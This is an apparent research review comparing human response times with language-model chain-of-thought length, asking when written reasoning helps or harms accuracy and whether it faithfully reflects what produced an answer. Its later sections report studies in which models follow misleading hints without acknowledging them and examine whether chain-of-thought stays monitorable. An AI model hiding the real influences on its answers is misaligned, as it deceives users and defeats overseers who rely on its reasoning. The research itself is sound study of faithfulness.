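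For individual decisions, the correlation between a person's time and a model's token count was only 0.15 to 0.19, partly because one person's timing is erratic. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged all the decisions for each of the 28 combinations of slurs. Each average covered nearly a thousand decisions, so differences between individual readers largely cancelled out. The higher correlation means that the same kinds of pair are difficult for models and people, but it gives a moderator much less reason to rely on the length of one chain-of-thought as a sign that a particular case is hard.

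In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) found weaker agreement between how long people and models took. In one example, people read "There was an accident on the highway" and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that traffic was worse than usual as a result. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 such inferences, and eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times.

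Kamath and colleagues measured disagreement among people by the differential entropy of their ratings,

h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx,

where f(x) describes how densely the ratings fall around the value x. The more widely the ratings spread, the higher h is. For ratings spread evenly over part of the scale, h is the logarithm of the width of that part, so ratings between 20 and 80 have a higher entropy than ratings between 40 and 60.

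The models tended to write longer reasoning for inferences on which people disagreed more. The rank correlation reached 0.50 for Gemini-3 and was at least 0.30 for most of the models. Reasoning length correlated less with human response time, reaching at most 0.25, for Qwen-3. People's response times correlated only weakly with their disagreement (0.31). If disagreement were the only link between Gemini-3's reasoning length and human response time, we would expect a correlation of about 0.16 (0.50 × 0.31), so the low correlations with response time are not surprising.

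One possible reason is that a model has more to write about when an inference is uncertain. Kamath and colleagues read 100 chains-of-thought, and in 90 of them the model considered alternatives, such as replacing a flat bicycle tyre instead of pumping it up. A person can sense that an outcome is uncertain and move the slider to 60 without listing the possibilities. The length of a chain-of-thought may therefore depend more on how many possibilities the model mentions than on how hard people find the question.

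Unlike people, the models also seldom gave ratings near the middle of the scale. When a model rated the same inference repeatedly, its ratings almost never varied as much as those of different people. In a smaller test with 30 of the inferences, raising the models' reasoning effort never significantly changed their median rating.

### The same difficulty, handled differently

The same problems can take people and models longer because those problems require more work. Multiplying 247 by 368 takes more steps than multiplying 24 by 36, whether someone does it in their head or a model writes out every partial product. That similarity would be real but would reveal little about how either multiplies. Marin Dujmović made this objection in a reply to the MIT study, and de Varda and colleagues answered that the similarity is a regularity worth explaining, whatever the process behind it. They do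 not claim to have found a common mechanism. MIT News reports that they still want to know whether models represent information the way the brain does.

Wang found that the models' token counts on the grid puzzles rose only weakly with human time (rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five models). Within the same puzzle, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, but the models' chains-of-thought were about 26% longer when they failed.

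Some people seem to have given up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful ones of similar length. People and models may therefore struggle with the same puzzles but differ in when they stop. But each model tried each puzzle only once, so the failed and successful attempts at a given puzzle came from different models. Comparing them can't show what one model does when it fails and then succeeds.

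The pattern was less clear on the other tasks. On the intuitive problems, the results were in the same direction as on the grids. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, but each model made only five to eight errors.

Models don't always write more on harder problems. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the sum. It was also less accurate on the two-step problem.

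### Does the extra text improve the answer?

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of the seven original tasks, including a setting with no chain-of-thought. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six, even though token counts had correlated with the time people took. Vankov and colleagues argue that if the correlations reflected human-like reasoning, answers should have improved with more reasoning and worsened with less.

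That inference is too strong for easy problems, since a model that already gets nearly everything right has little to gain from further reasoning. Wang left out arithmetic because all the reasoning models scored close to 100% on it. Arthur found that more reasoning effort raised accuracy on the hardest third of the stories. But the result shows that the length of a chain-of-thought can correlate with human response time even on tasks where writing it barely changes the score.

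Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and now reproduce that pattern. Davidson replies that learning from examples is only part of training, since many models are also rewarded for correct answers. An earlier experiment that Hu and Wang describe supports Davidson's reply. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning matched human times less well than the stronger model did (average correlation 0.34 versus 0.64). If imitation were the main reason models match human times, we would not expect such a large drop.

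The two sides also disagree about simple sums. Vankov and colleagues found that people took longer on two-digit additions than on one-digit ones, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as much for both, but the study used only 12 problems. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums across the full set of 168. Two GPT-OSS models wrote more on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, although these were the same 16 contrasts repeated at three effort settings. Changing the setting barely altered how much the models wrote about arithmetic, so the repeats add little evidence. It also did not noticeably change the correlations with human time on any task, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that the correlations are stable.

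Correlations between human response times and the length of a model's reasoning do not show whether the reasoning helps the model. Suppose four problems take people 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds, and a model writes 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens of reasoning about them. The correlation between the logarithms of the times and token counts is exactly 1, whether the reasoning raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 90% or lowers it from 90% to 60%. Liu and colleagues' comparison of overall accuracy with and without reasoning detects such a loss, but it does not show whether people and models find the same items difficult.

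Response times are also weak evidence about verbal thinking in people. The participants who judged stories, posts and highway accidents answered with a key, a click or a slider, and nobody asked them to put their thoughts into words. Time and accuracy also don't always change together, since thinking aloud tends to slow people down with little effect on their accuracy.

Wang proposes an experiment that would measure directly what additional reasoning does for a model. Researchers would give the same model the same problem many times, choose a token limit at random for each run, and estimate

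p(correct | do(B = b), model, item),

the chance of a right answer when they set the limit B to b tokens. The word "do" marks the difference from simply observing how much a model writes. Hard problems lead to both long chains-of-thought and wrong answers, so long reasoning can look harmful even when it helps. Choosing the limit at random removes that confusion. With a limit of zero, the model would be answering directly, so the experiment would extend Liu and colleagues' comparison from two conditions to a whole range. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, long failed attempts could be a reasonable price for solving more problems overall. If it levelled off while the model went on writing, the extra text would be adding little.

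## Why the effects match in some tasks and not in others

Choosing token limits at random would show how much reasoning helps or harms a given model on a given task. It would not explain why chain-of-thought lowered scores on letter strings, faces and exceptions but did not consistently lower them on contradictions, apartments and glasses. The table shows how the six tasks differ.

| Task | What people did | Reliability of the human effect | Model result with chain-of-thought | Information available | Memory available |
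|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | Explained a conflict before judging it | Consistent in five studies, all by one team | Large gains for two models, losses for two, little change for one | People: everyday causes. Models: also logic textbooks | Two short statements, easy for both |
| Apartments | Deliberated instead of doing a distracting task | Doubtful; the largest experiments found no clear difference in choices | Gains for most models; one often gave no answer | People: features. Models: features and their values | People: recall. Models: whole list in view |
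| Tilted glasses | Answered without imagining the tilt | Large, but mostly from one team | No clear change | People: experience with glasses. Models: a drawing without measurements | Drawing in view for both |
| Artificial grammars | Put into words what they had learned | Mixed | Losses for most models | Example strings for both | People: recall. Models: strings in view |
| Faces | Described a face before a line-up | Replicated; size depends on timing | Lower scores for all six models | People: a short video. Models: a picture | People: recall. Models: all pictures in view |
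| Exceptions | Explained why each item belonged to its category | Two experiments by one team | Slower learning in all three models | Similar features and feedback for both | People: recall. Models: earlier answers in view |

How reliably an effect appears in people is a poor predictor of whether it appears in models. Explaining a contradiction impaired people in all five of Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's studies, but chain-of-thought helped GPT-4o and Llama a great deal. The human evidence on grammar tasks is mixed, but chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4o's score on them by 23 points. With only six tasks, several explanations can fit these results about equally well, so we need experiments that would distinguish them.

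### Limits of language and a pull towards rules

Liu and colleagues attribute the three matches to weaknesses that people and models share: words capture fine detail poorly, and reasoning in words favours broad rules. On their conference poster, they add that people recognise a face mostly by how its features are arranged but tend to describe the features one by one.

Xie and Alanwar compare language to a compressed file. The word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand, so the word leaves out most of what distinguishes one car from another. They also cite evidence that language models' internal representations follow human categories but lose fine distinctions that people keep. Models might therefore lose more than people do when a description replaces a picture.

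Models can have trouble putting what they have learned into words, even when suitable words exist. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained models on 600 names paired with portraits of fictional people. The models could draw a named person accurately, but when they had to describe the same features in words, their accuracy was about a third as high and barely better than guessing. A few words would have been enough to describe the four features that the researchers checked.

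Models also lost accuracy on Liu's tasks when the details were easy to write down, such as a pair of letters or a vehicle's license plate. On faces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell at least as much when the options had different descriptions, so poor vocabulary can explain at most part of that result.

The evidence is stronger for a tendency to favour rules, since GPT-4o appeared to rely on the climate rule and invented a rule about the length of strings. But it also overlooked the plate type that had no exceptions, so a general preference for the broadest rule cannot fully explain its behaviour.

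Explaining did people no clear harm when the rule always held. The vehicle lists that Liu and colleagues gave to models had exceptions, so nobody knows whether chain-of-thought would still slow the models down without exceptions. An experiment could test this with lists that have none. If chain-of-thought still slowed the models down, the cause would have to be something other than a misleading rule.

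Testing whether the limits come from words themselves requires models that can reason without words. Xie and Alanwar point to models that reason in images or in continuous internal states and that outperform verbal chains of thought on several tasks. If words cause the harm, such a model should lose less accuracy on faces when it reasons without words than when it uses a chain of thought with similar compute.

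### Knowledge that only people or only models have

For contradictions and glasses, Liu and colleagues appeal to differences in knowledge: models have learned from logic textbooks, and people have handled glasses.

This explanation is hard to refute because it allows extra knowledge to turn harm into benefit and missing knowledge to remove the harm. It also doesn't explain why the effects match in some tasks and not in others. People have a lifetime of experience with faces, as they do with glasses, yet chain-of-thought still harmed the models on the face task. The difference is probably that GPT-4o could match many of the faces when it answered directly, while no model did much better on the glasses than a simple guessing strategy would. If so, the harm depends on whether a model has a working method that reasoning can disrupt, regardless of where that method came from.

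Training people in logic would test the idea for contradictions. Psychologists could randomly assign participants to a short course on conditional statements or to an unrelated course, and then have half of each group explain a contradiction before judging it. A higher overall score after the logic course would not settle the matter, since the course might help whether or not people explained anything. The relevant quantity is

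protection = (trained, explaining − trained, not explaining) − (untrained, explaining − untrained, not explaining).

Suppose explaining lowered accuracy from 90% to 85% in the trained group and from 80% to 60% in the untrained group. The protection would be the difference between these changes, −5 − (−20) = 15 points. A result near zero would suggest that something other than knowledge of logic keeps models from showing the human effect.

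For the glasses task, researchers could give the models the dimensions as numbers and test them with and without chain-of-thought. Working out the right marking from these numbers takes several steps, so if the models know the geometry, the numbers should help mainly when the models can write out the steps.

### A context window in place of working memory

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains on apartments to the context window, but the other results in the table are a reason to doubt that it explains the mismatch between models and people. Chain-of-thought still harmed the models in tasks where they had every example string, face or earlier answer in context. A large context window may be necessary for adding up 320 values, but it does not generally protect a model from the harm that verbal reasoning does to people.

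Nor does text in the context window amount to reliable memory. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles in which they had to keep track of an exact arrangement through a series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. If each move carried the same risk of error, the second figure would be 0.78³, or about 47%, so the risk seems to rise as the reasoning goes on. Guo and colleagues model the chance of an error at step d as 0.02 + 0.001d, which limits the chance of getting through m steps without an error to

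exp(−0.02m − 0.001 × m(m + 1)/2).

The formula gives an accuracy of 78% for 10 steps and about 34% for 30. The match with the measured accuracy is expected because Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to those measurements. Their result shows a model losing track long before its context window is full. It does not show that longer reasoning about the same puzzle makes a model worse, because they compared different puzzles. On their permutation puzzles, models that could run programs reached 76–94%, compared with 17–42% for models using only chain-of-thought. Guo and colleagues make no such prediction for tasks where an approximate answer is good enough, as it often is with the apartments.

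To isolate the effect of memory, researchers could test a model with and without chain-of-thought, showing it each apartment statement once and then removing it. If chain-of-thought helps because the list stays visible, the gains should shrink or turn into losses when the list is removed. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar setup, in which an agent has to rely on a separate memory. In the human version, some people would have both the statements and the values on paper while others worked from memory, which would go further than Thorsteinson and Withrow's test of note-taking.

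### Changes made when the experiments were adapted

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks might explain the mismatches. There is a good case for this, because the apartments came with scores, no prompt required a model to reconcile the contradictory statements, and the glass test had no equivalent of imagining the tilt.

The format of a question can matter a good deal. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three tests of social reasoning. On HiToM, a test about what one person believes another person believes, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning improved markedly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. The models had been looking for an option that seemed to fit instead of working out the answer. In the glasses task, Liu and colleagues added options instead.

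However, they also changed the three tasks where the effects matched, for example by leaving the first face in view. If changes of this size can remove a human effect, they can also lower scores in a way that only looks like such an effect. The adaptations therefore weaken the evidence for the apparent matches as well as for the mismatches.

An easy control would be to give people the same versions of the tasks that the models got. Nobody has reported how people do on the 100 drawings with four markings, or on apartments listed with the value of every feature. If deliberation helped people with the scored apartments, the mismatch would largely disappear. If people who described a face still did worse with all the pictures in front of them, the face result would match much more closely than it does now.

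### Poor direct answers leave more room to improve

When GPT-4o and Llama answered the contradictions directly, their accuracy was close to chance, so reasoning could hardly lower it. GPT-4o's direct answers on the strings and vehicles were accurate enough for reasoning to lower its score a great deal. These differences in direct accuracy account for the largest gains and most of the largest losses, without any comparison with people.

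Other research shows the same pattern when questions become harder. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-235B on date calculations at five levels of difficulty, with its reasoning mode on and off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Level | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.9 | 99.4 | 3.5 |
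| 2 | 95.5 | 97.6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 52.5 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 45.4 | 36.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is valuable only for problems of medium difficulty. Their figures do not support this, because the gain was largest at the hardest level, although the model still got most of those questions wrong. Even with reasoning off, the model wrote an average of 71 to 335 words per question, so the gains might have been larger compared with truly direct answers.

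Comparing models on a single task gives weaker evidence than it seems to. On the grammars, the models with the best direct answers tended to lose the most, and across the eight models that took the full test the correlation between direct score and change is −0.87. But the change is the chain-of-thought score minus the direct score, so a high direct score makes the change more negative by simple arithmetic. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, with standard deviations of 9.4 and 4.7 points as they have here, the expected correlation would be

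−9.4/√(9.4² + 4.7²) ≈ −0.89.

The observed correlation is therefore about what unrelated scores would produce, and it says little about why reasoning does harm.

Some results go against the explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 14 points on the easiest apartments, where it already scored 81%, and 12 on the hardest, where it scored 50%. On faces it had the most room to drop, at 97.8%, but dropped only 3 points. All the models had plenty of room to improve on the glasses, and none clearly did. Poor direct answers make a large gain possible, but the model also needs a method that works when written out.

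The best test would keep the model and the type of problem the same and vary how well the model answers directly. Zheng and colleagues came close to this. When they added examples to their problems, direct answering's lead over reasoning grew, as this explanation predicts. Researchers could run a similar experiment with contradictions by training GPT-4o to answer them directly and then checking whether reasoning still helped.

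### Do human studies lead to unusual model failures?

Whatever the cause, psychology might still be a good way to find tasks where chain-of-thought lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested this against 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from mathematics to common sense. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons each and averaged the changes in accuracy within each sample. None had a larger average fall than the 50 results from the six psychology tasks, and only 11 had at least as many comparisons in which accuracy fell.

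The table shows where the 50 results came from. The averages can be calculated from the published scores. For the exceptions, the test used differences in accuracy that Liu and colleagues published only for GPT-4o and only as a graph.

| Task | Results | Average change in points | Results that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 9 | −9.6 | 8 |
| Faces | 6 | −7.8 | 6 |
| Exceptions | 3 | Not published in full | Not published in full |
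| Contradictions | 15 | +10.9 | 5 |
| Tilted glasses | 5 | −2.6 | 3 |
| Apartments | 12 | −2.5 | 5 |

The average of the 47 published changes is only −0.3 points. Without Llama's three apartment results, which were low largely because it often gave no answer, the average is a gain of 1.9. The test therefore shows that chain-of-thought did worse than usual across the six tasks, not that it did much harm. The usual effect is a gain because the comparison set includes many mathematical and logical tasks.

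Simply avoiding symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic might have found tasks about as unfavourable to verbal reasoning as the six chosen using psychology. In the published studies that Sprague and colleagues reviewed, the average gain outside those subjects was just 0.7 points. A fairer test would compare the six tasks only with non-mathematical ones.

The 50 results are also not independent. All 15 results on contradictions come from five models answering the same kind of question, and GPT-4o's direct answers to the grammar questions count in two of the nine results. Statisticians can estimate how many independent results such a set is worth:

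effective number = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of results, m is the average number per task and ρ is the correlation between results from the same task. Here n is 50 and m is about 8.3. If ρ were 0.5, the 50 results would be worth about 11 independent ones, and if it were 1, they would be worth six. Drawing comparisons one at a time, as Liu and colleagues did, ignores this and makes chance look less likely than it is. Drawing whole tasks at random, with all their models, would avoid the problem.

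The method looks more useful when it includes a reason to expect the same weakness in models. The grammar and face results show an average fall of 8.9 points, far from the usual effect of chain-of-thought. That is encouraging, but the claim is based on only three tasks. New tasks with predictions published in advance would provide much stronger evidence.

### When does longer reasoning lower accuracy?

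Researchers call unnecessarily long reasoning "overthinking", a term that covers both wasted text and wrong answers. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured both with easy questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Four models that could run with reasoning on or off were 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate with it on, using about 700 to 1,600 tokens per question. Scores had much more room to fall than to rise, because another model had answered each general-knowledge question correctly in all eight attempts before the question was added to the test.

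Reasoning nevertheless does very badly on Aggarwal and colleagues' main score for these questions. The score counts a right answer only if the reasoning stays below a token limit, and averages the result over limits up to 1,000. A right answer after 600 tokens therefore earns 0.4 out of 1. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly but scored only 14.6 out of 100 because it used so many tokens.

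A review by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that accuracy on harder questions often rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls, and that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning than right ones. Much of this evidence is correlational. For example, *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found overthinking in 37% to 62% of responses on a difficult set of multi-step questions, depending on the model, and called it a systematic source of errors. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) found that models acting as agents performed worse as their overthinking scores rose. Neither finding shows that the same model would have succeeded if it had stopped earlier.

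Interrupting a model during its reasoning gives a better comparison, because the question stays the same. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) made six models answer at different points in their reasoning and located the peak of their accuracy. On average, 64% of the reasoning came after the peak. This is weaker evidence against long reasoning than it may seem, because about half would come after the peak even if accuracy stayed level throughout and only random variation decided where the highest measurement fell.

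Gong and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning directly. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. On the two other social tests, the setting made almost no difference. The researchers limited most models' replies to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some of them off before the answer. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. This could mean that further reasoning was harmful, or that the model now had room to finish. Llama's failure on the apartments could also have either explanation.

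Bogdan (2026) makes the clearest advance prediction in *Free Energy Heuristics*, arguing that further reasoning does harm when a model cannot estimate how reliable its own reasons are. The idea draws on psychological research into simple rules of thumb, such as deciding by only the single best clue, which sometimes match or beat methods that use all the available information. If the weight of each further clue is uncertain, adding it can bring in more error than information.

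Seven models each answered 45 questions five times at each of five reasoning lengths, for a total of 7,875 responses. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5) on questions such as forecasts of one-off events and moral dilemmas, but not on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. However, accuracy is hard to define when a question has no settled answer, such as which of two similar patients should receive a ventilator, so the drop may partly reflect how the responses were scored.

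Bogdan's proposal would explain some of the differences between Liu's tasks. A model can check a sum or the form of a contradiction, but it has little way to check whether ear shape is useful for recognizing a face, or whether length matters in a hidden grammar. The vehicle task is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o could have checked its answers by looking up the plates.

### No rerun of the six tasks on newer models

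Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all six tasks on newer models. Liu and colleagues released their materials as a benchmark, so other researchers could run the tasks on models whose reasoning can be switched off. The later evidence comes from related tests, such as Gupta and colleagues' grammars, where chain-of-thought did not hurt GPT-5's performance.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the grammar result to tests of implicit social bias. It suggests that these tests may draw on the same kind of statistical learning as the letter strings, so reasoning might change a model's responses to them too. Reasoning did reduce bias in some cases. If reasoning weakens the influence of learned associations, it would do harm when those associations give the right answer but help when they are prejudices.

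Rerunning the tests on newer models would also help separate the explanations. If GPT-4o gained on contradictions mainly because its direct answers were poor, the gain should shrink in models that can spot a contradiction without reasoning first. If reasoning hurts face matching because words describe faces poorly, the harm should persist even in models that match faces well when answering directly, as long as they still reason in text.

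## What a model's written reasoning can show about its answer

Someone who asks a model a question usually sees one answer, sometimes with the reasoning that came before it, and has to decide how much that reasoning tells them. The reasoning may have affected the answer, it may describe what produced the answer, and it may sound like a person thinking, but none of these guarantees the others. Researchers call a chain-of-thought faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the answer. Reasoning that sounds like a person thinking can suggest that the model has a person's limits.

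In the six tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on contradictions by about 40 points and lowered it on letter strings by 23, so writing out reasoning clearly affected its answers. But they compared a whole chain-of-thought with none, which cannot show that any particular step mattered, or even that the words did. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. A dot carries no information about the problem, but writing it gives the model another round of computation.

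GPT-4o's direct answers to the letter strings were usually right but came without an explanation. When it wrote out its reasoning, it described a method but was less accurate, so it probably had not used that method for its direct answers. Its chain-of-thought still let readers spot an error, since counting the letters shows that its seven-letter rule for DGBDQC was false. Testing whether that error caused the model to reject the string would require correcting the false statement and letting the model continue.

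The apartment task shows why human-sounding text is a poor guide to a model's limits. A model that writes "the kitchen is small, but the street is quiet" sounds like a person weighing a choice, but it has the whole list in its context window, so it may not share a person's memory limit.

### People also misreport the causes of their judgements

People's explanations of their own judgements can be wrong too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people did not report something that had demonstrably influenced them. In one, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not heartbeats, yet they did not say they were less afraid.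 In another experiment, people changed their opinion after writing an essay against it, then reported that they had held the new opinion all along.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly have caused them. Such explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. In their best-known example, people chose between identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality.

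Even this example can be interpreted in several ways. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that the position of a pair may have made it look brighter to some people, who then correctly reported that they chose it for its brightness. Others may have thought they were being asked to justify their choice and never tried to say what caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision, which is different from knowing how they made it. An early reply, Adair and Spinner's *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), points out that the way experimenters ask can shape what people say, and defends verbal reports as a rich source of data.

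Ericsson and Simon defended thinking aloud, and *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* presents Nisbett and Wilson as their opponents, but the two sides were partly discussing different kinds of report. According to *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's accounts of why they think something but accepted that people know what they are attending to. A person who says "carry the 2" is reporting what they are attending to.

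People can also be accurate about why they chose something. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 people for *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the traffic nearby. They then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

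About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report accurately, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about the shortcuts they had used to combine the attributes. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, so those people probably knew something they could not have learned by watching themselves choose.

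These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's examples, because the size of a home is a noticeable and plausible reason for renting it, while the position of a stocking is not such a reason for choosing it. We might likewise expect models to mention some influences and leave out others. But Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained themselves afterwards, when the explanation could no longer affect the judgement, whereas a model writes its chain-of-thought first and computes the answer from it. The text can therefore be one cause of the answer even when it leaves out another.

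### Hints that a model follows without mentioning them

The usual test of faithfulness in models resembles the stocking experiment. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the chain-of-thought mentions this influence. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

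In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 freely downloadable reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Individual models' rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The developer's training method predicted a model's rate better than the model's size did. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the responses, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

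A person who reads only a model's answer can miss influences that the model acknowledged in its chain-of-thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain-of-thought but not in its answer to the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Some omissions are to be expected, because an answer is usually a short summary.

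Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain-of-thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They took cases that fail the hint test and replaced the whole chain-of-thought with three dots. For several small models the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the text had affected those answers without mentioning the hint. For example, a model may write arguments for the professor's option and never mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava also separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the text from the rest, and found that texts that never mention a hint can still carry some of its influence.

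Their other argument is weaker. They let models answer repeatedly and counted how often at least one chain-of-thought mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts and a professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90%. If the chance of a mention is p each time, the chance of at least one in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

so a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A reader with a single chain-of-thought would still usually find no mention. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's formatting.

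Models find it harder to follow a hint without mentioning it when using the hint requires computation. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on difficult science questions that each model could normally answer. Simple hints stated a wrong answer outright, while complex hints gave a calculation whose result pointed to the wrong answer. With simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than expected by chance, by 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With complex hints, this excess nearly disappeared in most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but it almost always mentioned them.

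The likely reason is that a model that cannot do the calculation in one step has to write it down. Dhoot and colleagues measure this by

necessity = accuracy with chain-of-thought − accuracy with direct answering.

For multiplying large numbers, necessity was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 but between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5, so whether a task requires writing can depend on the model. Models also tended to write out hints they could have worked out silently, perhaps because of their training, so necessity does not fully explain when they write out a hint. A model that ignores a complex hint may be unable to work it out, or may be less inclined to follow it after spelling it out.

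This measure is the comparison Liu and colleagues made. GPT-4o's necessity was about 0.41 for contradictions built from MNLI sentences and −0.23 for letter strings. The negative figure means GPT-4o did not need its chain-of-thought to judge the strings, but the chain-of-thought still changed many of its answers.

### Deleting a step

To find out whether particular steps matter, researchers change them. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. They also gave the models each sentence alone, to see whether it was enough to produce the original answer. Their score multiplies the two results:

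score = share of removals that change the answer × (1 − share of single sentences that are enough).

On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence from Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on math word problems rose from 2% to 96% when it reasoned first, but removing any one sentence of that reasoning almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the steps are interchangeable.

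A model may have needed a written step even if deleting that step leaves its answer unchanged, because later steps can preserve the result. Suppose a model multiplying 24 by 36 has written 144, 720 and then 864. If someone deletes the 144, the model can still read the answer from the last line, even though it needed the 144 to get there. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this problem in its experiments. After the researchers removed an important step, models recovered the right answer from the remaining ones.

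Basu and Chakraborty's highest score also needs caution. When they removed sentences from o4-mini's reasoning about whether film reviews were positive or negative, the OpenAI model changed its answer 88.3% of the time, and a single sentence was enough to reproduce the original answer only 1.6% of the time. They interpret this as genuine reasoning. But guessing between two answers would reproduce the original about half the time, so the 1.6% rate suggests that o4-mini usually gave no usable answer to the altered text. OpenAI also keeps the raw chain-of-thought of its reasoning models private, so the deleted sentences must have come from the explanation that o4-mini shows users.

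### Altering a step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoided the problem of repetition. They put an error into one step of the model's reasoning, such as a 7 in place of a 2, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on easy math problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

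Jia and Mu had altered numbers only in the easy problems and statements in the others, so they also swapped the two kinds of error. Altered statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on the easy math, and altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic. Task difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error. We would expect this if written steps store results that the model could not otherwise compute. When the problem is easy, the model can work out the number again from the question. It may also correct the error without writing the correction down, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the original step was useless.

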